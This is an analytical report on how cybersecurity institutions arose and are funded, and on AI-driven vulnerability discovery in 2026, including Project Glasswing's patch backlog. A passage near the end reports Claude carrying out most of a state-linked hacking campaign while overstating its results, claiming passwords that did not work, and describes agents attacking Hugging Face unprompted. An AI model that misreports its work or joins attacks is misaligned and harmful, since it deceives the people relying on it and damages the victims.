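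## How cybersecurity institutions grew, and which of them everyone depends on

Nobody has ever been in charge of keeping the internet secure. Software makers fix their own products, independent researchers look for flaws in them, and owners decide when to install the fixes. This makes cybersecurity one of the best-known candidates for emergent defence. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, credit bug bounties, automated testing and better patching with containing the early internet worms without restricting access to computers. But several of the institutions that connect these efforts began with a government decision, and some still depend on a single government's money.

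### The Morris worm and the first response centre

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Because of a design mistake, it repeatedly copied itself onto the same machines until they were too slow to use. Within hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris worm*.

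Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm overnight and wrote fixes. Distributing the fixes was harder, because people normally asked for help over the network the worm was clogging, and many sites had disconnected from it. A friend of Morris's anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but they took more than a day to get through.

William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two officials at the American defence research agency DARPA, helped check the repairs and pass them on. Communications of the ACM recounts that within days they sent the agency's head a memo recommending a permanent team, staffed around the clock. On 14 November a senior DARPA official ran into the head of a federally funded software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to put the team there, according to Claims Journal (2015). The team became the Computer Emergency Response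 Team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

CERT/CC took reports of attacks and flaws, passed them to software makers and published advice, but could not give anyone orders. Other countries, companies and universities set up their own teams, and in 1990 some of these teams formed an international forum, FIRST, which now has hundreds of members. The volunteers of 1988 had produced the repairs without a plan, but they lacked a contact point that everyone knew about, and a government paid for one.

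### Warnings, names, rewards and deadlines

Competitors have good reason to warn each other about attacks, but they may fear lawsuits if they do. In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive encouraging the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up centres for sharing warnings. Banks founded theirs in 1999, and other sectors followed. Members' fees pay for most of these groups. Since 2015 the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has protected companies from some legal liability, including under competition law, when they share signs of an attack.

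That law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Michael Daniel, who leads one of the sharing organisations, has not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies that already share information thus seem to keep doing so during a gap in legal protection, at least when they expect Congress to close it. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

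People also need to know whether they are talking about the same flaw. In the 1990s each security company used its own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanning programs could not easily tell whether both had found the same one. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government, started a common list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw on it gets a number, such as CVE-2017-0144. More than 530 software makers, research groups and national agencies can also assign numbers to flaws within their own areas, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

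A CVE record may contain little more than a short description. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) since 2005. NVD analysts add a severity score, the type of flaw and a machine-readable list of affected products. Security software can then automatically match new flaws to an organisation's computers.

Without government prompting, companies began paying outsiders to find flaws in their software. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered rewards in 1995, and these "bug bounties" later became common. Companies that offer them compete with buyers who want to keep a flaw secret and use it. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to break into an iPhone remotely, while Apple's bounty programme, announced a year later, paid at most $200,000.

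Fuzzing, a form of automated software testing, began at the University of Wisconsin. In 1988 the computer scientist Barton Miller was connected to a university computer by telephone during a storm and noticed that noise on the line made programs crash. His students then fed random characters to common programs and crashed a quarter to a third of them. Fuzzing finds flaws because programmers seldom plan for meaningless input. Researchers published many of their tools for free, and since 2016 Google has paid to fuzz widely used open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify.

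A researcher who finds a flaw must decide when to publish it. Publishing immediately helps attackers, but waiting indefinitely means the maker may never repair the flaw. From 2000 CERT/CC normally published after 45 days. In 2014 Google formed a research team, Project Zero, that gave makers 90 days, and many other researchers adopted the same deadline. The deadline works because makers dread publicity about unrepaired flaws. Governments have mostly endorsed the practice after researchers had established it. In July 2026, for example, American agencies and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued guidance on running disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

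| Institution | Who began it | Who pays | Whom it can compel | What would stop without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | DARPA, 1988 | Mainly the US government | Nobody | A neutral go-between for flaws that affect many makers, though national teams could do much of this |
| Sector sharing groups | Industries, at the US government's urging, from 1999 | Mostly their members | Nobody | Fast warnings between competitors |
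| CVE | MITRE, 1999 | The US government; numbering authorities cover their own work | Only the numbering authorities, through its rules | Common names for new flaws |
| NVD | NIST, 2005 | The US government | Nobody | Free details that security software can read |
| Bug bounties | Netscape, 1995 | Software makers | Nobody | Paid searching by outsiders, some of whom might sell to attackers |
| Automated testing | University researchers, 1988 | Universities and companies | Nobody | Mass testing of free software; the tools themselves would remain |
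| 90-day deadline | Google, 2014 | Researchers and their employers | Software makers, through the threat of publicity | Pressure on slow makers |

None of these institutions can make a hospital or a company install a security fix. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors CVE, can order federal civilian agencies to install one, but its orders don't bind anyone outside the government. Regulators in some industries have similar powers, and the European Union has begun to impose duties on product makers and on operators of important services. For most of the internet's history, though, the system has depended on owners choosing to install fixes.

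### Conficker: control without a cure

In October 2008 Microsoft issued an emergency fix for a flaw in Windows. A worm called Conficker appeared the next month and spread through machines whose owners had not installed the fix. Each day, all the infected machines generated the same new list of 250 internet addresses and tried each one for instructions. Whoever controlled the worm needed to register only one of these addresses to command the machines.

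Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm chose its internet addresses and began to register them first. At about $10 each, 250 addresses a day cost nearly $1 million a year, and Rick Wesson, one of the researchers, paid for some of the early ones himself. In early 2009 Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to register the worm's addresses together.

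The worm's authors responded in March with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across about 110 national and other domains. Buying them would have cost around $500,000 a day. The group had no authority over any of the registries that managed these domains, but within a few weeks it persuaded registries around the world to block the addresses instead.

Each machine running the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so if the group had missed one address, it would have reached 1 per cent of the machines that day. Missing one address a day for a month would have exposed about 26 per cent. With the earlier version, one mistake could have given the attackers control of nearly all of them. The new version took far more work to block, but each lapse would have done less damage.

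The group kept the worm's authors from using most of the infected machines, though some received new instructions directly from other infected machines. But it could not clean other people's computers, and millions were still infected years later. A 2011 review for the US Department of Homeland Security counted this as the group's greatest failure. Conficker shows that skilled volunteers can organise a defence when a few hundred people control the means to carry it out, but can do much less when the work falls to millions of owners, many of whom don't know they have a problem.

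### WannaCry and NotPetya: repairs that stayed on the shelf

The US National Security Agency had found another flaw in Windows, CVE-2017-0144, and built a tool to exploit it. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, the month after Microsoft issued a fix. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used the same flaw to lock the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and demand payment.

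In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost at £92 million. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows for which the repair was available. The National Audit Office found that the NHS's national technology body had told trusts in March and April to install it, but could not make them do so or check whether they had. The technology body had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Although the NHS is about as centralised as a health system gets, its trusts made their own decisions about computer security, with a central body to advise them.

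Marcus Hutchins, a young British security researcher, stopped most of the spread that evening. He noticed that the worm contacted an unregistered internet address and bought the address for about $10, a routine step for tracking infections. The worm turned out to shut itself down if the address answered. It was luck that WannaCry had such a switch, but Hutchins found it through skill and habit. The shutdown did not unlock machines that WannaCry had already locked.

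Six weeks later, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It used the same flaw but could also steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to log in to others. An organisation that had installed the repair on 99 of its 100 computers could therefore still lose all of them, as in the weakest-link model. The White House estimated the damage worldwide at $10 billion.

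The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all the servers that held its records of users and their access rights. One copy survived because a power cut had disconnected the Ghana office before the worm arrived. Maersk then reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. The recovery took much skill and organisation, but it would have been much slower without the power cut.

### XZ Utils: half a second

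XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to issue new versions, and in February 2024 added a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on a vast number of servers.

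In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was running speed tests for another project and noticed that logins took half a second longer than usual. Freund remembered some odd error messages from an earlier test, traced both problems to XZ Utils and published a detailed warning about the backdoor in it. The backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux but hardly any of the stable versions that most companies use.

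Freund's discovery took both luck and skill. A delay of a fifth of a second might have gone unnoticed, as might half a second on someone else's computer. The organised response came only afterwards. Freund told the developers of the main Linux versions privately before publishing, and within hours they had withdrawn the affected releases, the flaw had a CVE number and CISA had issued an alert. No part of the system had been checking for an attacker who would spend two years earning a volunteer's trust, and none of the companies that relied on the program had made sure that it had more than one maintainer.

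### The day CVE nearly lost its funding

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract to run CVE was about to expire without a renewal. The contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. Within hours, CISA extended it for 11 months. Government Executive reported that an official later blamed a delay on a broad review of contracts. In *CVE program averts swift end*, a message to the mailing list where Freund had published the XZ warning, Behlendorf (2025) doubted that anyone could take American funding for granted for a long time to come.

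If the money had stopped, MITRE would have stopped handing out new blocks of numbers and settling disputes. The list would not have vanished at once, because people had copies of the existing records and numbering authorities could have used the numbers they had already reserved. But after a while, different organisations would probably have given the same flaw different names, as they did in the 1990s.

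Alternatives appeared almost immediately. Members of CVE's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the programme, Government Technology reported. Luxembourg's response centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European vulnerability database. These responses are some of the best evidence that separate parties will step in when a shared service is in danger, but none of the alternatives has yet had to replace CVE. ENISA's database still relies on CVE numbers, and the agency says it aims to strengthen the programme.

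By March 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reports that CVE appears to have moved to a protected part of CISA's budget, which would prevent another sudden expiry. Even CVE's board members have not seen the terms. A proposal to give the programme a basis in law and a 15-member board failed to get a vote in the House of Representatives in July.

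Authority over CVE is also spreading. ENISA now oversees a group of European numbering authorities and wants to rise to the same level as CISA and MITRE. Government Executive describes a plan in which bodies in Europe, Japan and perhaps elsewhere would each support the numbering authorities in their region. This would be fairly pure polycentric governance, though the American government would still pay for the core of the CVE system.

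The programme is also strained by the growing number of records. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that new records for the year passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, partly because researchers now use AI to find flaws. A September forecast, still cited that week in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026), was 96,000 for the whole year. CISA also published a plan in September to improve the quality of records. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), the software specialist Tom Alrich objects that the plan ignores the main problem, which is that a large and growing share of records do not identify the affected product in machine-readable form.

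### The slow decline of the National Vulnerability Database

The NVD is responsible for adding those product details, and it has fallen far behind. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to two failures that coincided. NIST had no replacement ready when the contract for its analysts lapsed in February 2024. It had known since July 2022 that the contractor could not bid for the next contract, which was reserved for small businesses, because a larger company had bought the firm. CISA had also stopped paying its share of the NVD's funding, which in 2023 was $3.8 million, about half the total.

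Work almost stopped. A new contract began in May, but the new analysts were not fully trained until November. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required analysing about 6,200 records a month, but it never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST took longer than one working day to analyse 34 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

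CISA responded to the breakdown by starting its own analysis programme in May 2024. The two agencies did not coordinate. They hired the same contractor and duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. Having two sources made the system a little more robust, but since both agencies belonged to the same government, they could easily have agreed to divide the work.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported security flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are using or that affect critical software, and has set aside most of the old backlog. It analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but that pace would cover only about two fifths of those reported in 2026. The US government has also announced a new clearing house for flaws, Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports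 that experts called the promises made for Gold Eagle overblown but said it might help organisations decide what to repair first.

The decline has not caused a visible disaster, which suggests that the NVD is less essential than it seemed. In a survey by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 75 per cent of the security professionals who responded relied on it less than before. But the respondents had signed an open letter about the problem, so they were unusually well placed to find substitutes. Large companies can buy the same data commercially or pay staff to analyse flaws, but a small hospital may not learn which of its machines are at risk.

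### Self-organised, or resting on a few public centres?

Most of this work was decentralised. No authority told Netscape to pay for bug reports, Google to set a deadline or Freund to investigate a half-second delay. Companies and volunteers found most of the flaws and wrote nearly all the repairs. Most of the rules they follow began as one organisation's practice, which others copied because it worked.

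The whole world uses CERT/CC, CVE and the NVD, but all three depend on American public money. When one party pays and the others free ride, the service tends to be underfunded. The NVD's entire funding in 2023 was roughly $7.6 million, less than a tenth of what WannaCry cost the NHS.

A government can fund a shared service without coordinating everyone who uses it. CISA pays for the CVE numbering system, but of the users of CVE numbers, it can order only federal civilian agencies to repair a flaw. The system is therefore better described as polycentric, with a few shared services that everyone depends on, than as spontaneous or centrally run. Its greatest institutional weakness has been its reliance on a single funder. More money from other governments and from companies that use CVE would reduce that reliance without creating central control.

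It is harder to say whether the shared services would have arisen without the state. The CVE Foundation was founded within a day, which suggests that companies and foreign governments would eventually have built something. But its founders already had a programme to save, with 25 years of records and hundreds of trained numbering authorities. In the decade before 1999, the security companies did not produce a common list on their own.

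### What survival proves

The internet has come through every attack so far, but this doesn't show that its defences are good enough, partly because there have been few large attacks. Suppose there have been 20 serious ones, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe from which society could not easily recover. There would still be about a one in eight chance of avoiding catastrophe every time, so a clean record can't rule out a substantial risk.

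The attackers also had reasons to hold back. Criminals need their victims to stay in business and pay, and states may keep their most damaging tools for a war. Past attacks are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker had no such reasons. The record is incomplete too, because successful backdoors go undiscovered. If reviewers notice one in ten attempts like the one on XZ Utils, they miss nine for each one they catch, but nobody knows the true proportion.

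The survival of the overall system can also hide serious losses for individual organisations and the people who rely on them. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one of them later reported that the wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. That December someone used a stolen password to take records on tens of millions of pupils from PowerSchool, which supplies software to North American schools. KNP, a 158-year-old British haulage group, collapsed in 2023 after criminals apparently guessed an employee's password, and about 700 people lost their jobs.

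In 2011 the security specialist Wendy Nather described organisations like these as being below a "security poverty line". They can't afford specialists, they often run old equipment that is hard to update, and they have little influence over their suppliers. Free information helps them only if someone has time to act on it. Kapoor and Narayanan regard cybersecurity as a success for resilience, but they too list hospitals, schools and small government agencies among those that remain poorly defended.

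Groups that share information about cyber threats work best for members that can pay. For years the American government subsidised one for states, towns and public schools, and the group gave thousands of small organisations free warnings and basic tools. The government withdrew the money in September 2025, and the group began to charge membership fees.

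## Speed: finding and repairing software flaws with AI in 2026

Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to take rare skill, which limited both attackers and defenders. In 2026 AI made it much easier. In April the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at this work, and within weeks they were finding flaws faster than people could repair them. Whether this makes software safer depends largely on whether defenders repair the flaws before attackers exploit them.

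### Who gains from cheaper discovery

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Military writers often express it as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half of a border achieves little, because attackers go round it. A defender who pays twice as much to finish the wall therefore gets far more than twice the protection.

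They apply the idea to a computer system with N flaws. Attackers find A of them, defenders find D, and the two sides search independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed, so the number they can expect to use is

A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find ten. On average, the defenders will have found only one of the attackers' ten, leaving nine that the attackers can use. If each side finds 50, the attackers have 25 usable flaws. If each finds 90, the attackers again have nine, and if each finds all 100, they have none. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

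In this model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, someone has to repair it first. The last column of the table shows what happens if defenders repair only 40 per cent of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders repair 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 21 | 26.4 |
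| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 57.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

When defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, as here, the attackers' position never stops improving. AI that only finds flaws can't produce the good outcome of the original model.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, although software changes constantly and even repairs can introduce flaws. They further assume that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. This favours defenders who repair promptly but hurts those with a long backlog, because attackers will know about most of the flaws still awaiting repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

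People use the term "offence-defence balance" for different things, including how much damage attacks do and how hard they are to carry out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking which side the balance favours overall is probably not very useful, since the goal is to shift it towards defence either way. The balance also varies between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. Even within software, the balance is different for a browser maker than for a village clinic.

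### The adaptation buffer

Defenders do better if they get a new capability before attackers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is temporary because the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Permanent restrictions would have to become more and more intrusive, but society can still use the time before a capability spreads.

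Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can get better at predicting which capabilities are coming, so that preparation starts earlier. For cybersecurity, preparation might include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI skills into defensive products before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack.

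Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first. In May it explained that no one, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that many other companies would soon have one as capable. No government directed the effort, so it counts as emergent defence, though a single company chose who received the early protection.

Access then widened in stages. In August Anthropic began running its code-scanning product, Claude Security, on a newer model called Mythos 5. Customers could scan code they owned and see the results without using the model directly, SecurityWeek reported. In October the company expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 tasks with the model Claude Opus 5.5. Its safeguards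 blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users approved for defensive work. They blocked none for users approved to carry out simulated attacks, for whom the model completed 34 of the 50.

These controls work only while the model stays on the company's computers. The buffer ends when somebody releases an equally capable model that users can run without such safeguards. For simpler flaws, the buffer had ended before the project began, because many publicly available models could already find large numbers of them, according to Anthropic. Toner warns that a buffer may also end suddenly if someone discovers a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking.

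### Five steps and a queue

A software flaw stays dangerous until defenders complete five steps. Someone has to discover it, verify that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and each owner has to install it. The exposure window lasts from when an attacker could first find the flaw until the owner installs the patch. If AI cuts discovery from months to hours but patching and installation take as long as before, the window hardly shrinks.

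Suppose maintainers receive 500 valid reports a week and can repair 200 flaws. The backlog grows by 300 a week and reaches 3,600 after 12 weeks. If the maintainers work through the list in order, a report that arrives then will wait 18 weeks. From about the ninth week, every new report waits longer than the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before they publish. Doubling the number of reports would raise the 12-week backlog to 9,600 without increasing the 2,400 repairs made in that time. With the original 500 reports a week, raising repairs from 200 to 300 a week would reduce the backlog from 3,600 to 2,400.

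Sorting the reports by severity can help more than either. If only 50 of each week's 500 flaws are serious and the maintainers can tell which, they can repair those immediately and let the minor ones wait. This works only if the severity ratings are reliable. If whoever sends the reports marks 450 of them as serious, the maintainers still can't tell which 50 to repair first.

Small differences in speed can matter a lot once attackers are inside a network. In the model of *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the chance of at least one breach is especially sensitive to how fast defenders detect an intruder relative to how fast the intruder gets past each defence. Defenders who fall behind need proportionately more layers of protection to stay equally safe. They can also slow attackers by requiring a person's approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers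 or locking accounts. These measures cost little and work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. In their first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

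Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The model worked out how an attacker could forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, which would make a fake bank site look genuine. The maintainers have since repaired the flaw.

By late May the scans had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Anthropic paid six outside security firms to reproduce the flaws and reassess their severity, and the number fell at every step:

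| Open-source flaws rated serious, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Real and serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, so more patches would follow. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may have missed those fixes. Maintainers were also already overloaded, partly by a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

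Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the first three weeks after Claude Security became available, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed that, by 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the work. A company can assign paid staff to its own code, while an open-source repair usually needs a volunteer and a careful exchange with the person who found the flaw. Money probably matters more than whether the code is open. Firefox, for example, is also open source, but Mozilla pays people to maintain it.

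The newest official count, which Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, shows both more repairs and a longer queue:

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

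The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent. But in each of those 23 weeks, on average, Anthropic added about 150 reports and maintainers released about 23 patches. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The actual workload is probably smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check and some of those will be wrong.

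Verification also has a backlog. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 per cent. About 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported. Anthropic had also not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity.

In October Anthropic tried to relieve this bottleneck by letting maintainers request a scan and judge the results themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for everything at once, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The November total is lower because Anthropic later found many duplicates and stopped counting them. Maintainers who want the raw results can now get them sooner, but these maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to do the checking that paid specialists did before.

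### Disputes over the figures

The harshest published assessments come from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in September, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches at the same time. By November the ledger's total had risen by 15 to 217, and the dashboard's by 208 to 629.

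KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, found that VulnCheck had quoted its numbers correctly but had chosen the less favourable set. The dashboard includes patches by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report, so it is probably the better guide to how many flaws have a patch. The ledger is easier for outsiders to examine.

The choice of denominator matters even more. The 217 fixes in the ledger are 0.6 per cent of all candidates, which makes the project look like an almost complete failure. The 629 patches on the dashboard are 12 per cent of the flaws reported to maintainers. The lower percentage includes candidates that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't repair, which means it mixes Anthropic's delays in checking and reporting with the maintainers' delays in repairing.

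VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also cites about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that others found the same flaws while Anthropic had yet to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show that the early totals were too high, not that others found the flaws first. The 18 flaws Garrity cites, which maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, are better evidence of the downside of delay.

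VulnCheck's doubts about severity are well founded. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. A label that applies to nine flaws in ten doesn't help much in deciding what to repair first. The outside firms' ratings in May also support these doubts, since they confirmed only 62.4 per cent of supposedly serious flaws as real and serious.

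The 94.2 per cent accuracy rate also needs careful interpretation. It covers only the 17 per cent of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it counts as accurate any flaw that someone had already reported or that the maintainer sees no need to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had much worse results with a recent batch. Of the 34 reports assessed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided. In May, only one of five supposedly confirmed findings had turned out to be a flaw, and it was minor. Each mistaken report took someone's time. One project can't establish the overall rate, and curl's code has had years of unusually close scrutiny, so few serious flaws may be left to find.

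In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches, thought something about the data was "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but the evidence on that point favours Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and it also led two new academic tests of exploiting flaws.

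The complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Anthropic withholds details so that attackers can't use them before people have installed the patches, which is normal practice. Its ledger contains a coded fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can check that the details match once they are published. This prevents the company from altering a finding afterwards, but outsiders still can't judge the thousands of findings that remain secret. The explanation that the reports were recent is also weaker now, because the 90 days for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, most of the reports would still have had no patch in November, unless many were duplicates or mistakes.

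Both sides have commercial interests. VulnCheck ends its criticism with an advertisement for its own data, and Anthropic sells the models it praises. KIberblick runs a small scanning service as well, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects after checking each one by hand. Maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of them. That rate is much better than Glasswing's, but the scale is so small that the result mainly confirms how much work human checking takes.

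### Are attackers using the flaws?

By 9 November VulnCheck had traced 442 published CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Attackers had used two of the flaws, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in a file server made by Rejetto. VulnCheck infers that the danger was exaggerated. The low number of exploited flaws is reassuring about those that have become public, but it is weak evidence about the thousands that remain secret and unrepaired, or about flaws that attackers have found with their own AI models.

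The time defenders have to apply a patch before attackers exploit the flaw was shrinking before models like Mythos existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took 63 days on average to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. A patch helps attackers because they can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong, and AI is good at such comparisons. Yet owners typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, according to research by the rating agency Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. The studies cover different years and flaws, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, but attackers plainly have weeks to strike.

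AI systems can now carry out much of an attack themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude exaggerated some of its results, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents acted without any criminal directing them.

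These cases show what AI can do but not how often attackers use it. As with fraud, the victim may be unable to tell whether the attacker used AI. A hospital deciding whether to spend more on security is therefore better off tracking the total number of attacks than waiting for reliable figures on those that involve AI.

### Who is ahead

Large software companies are probably gaining on attackers. They own their code, employ people who can repair it and can often send updates straight to customers. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, released more than five times as many patches as usual in one update, and Oracle says it is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. In October Anthropic said that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Outsiders can't tell how many of these Glasswing's partners have repaired, because companies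 often patch their own products quietly.

These companies can also use AI to check software before releasing it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to fix it before release, which meant the flaw had no exposure window. Large companies still make serious mistakes, and Murphy and Stone note that American investigators blamed a 2023 breach at Microsoft partly on an inadequate security culture.

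At least for now, open-source projects are receiving reports of flaws faster than they can repair them, and some have begun to change their rules. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which saves its maintainers from handling them confidentially but also shows the flaws to attackers. This trade-off is sensible for minor flaws if their severity is rated correctly.

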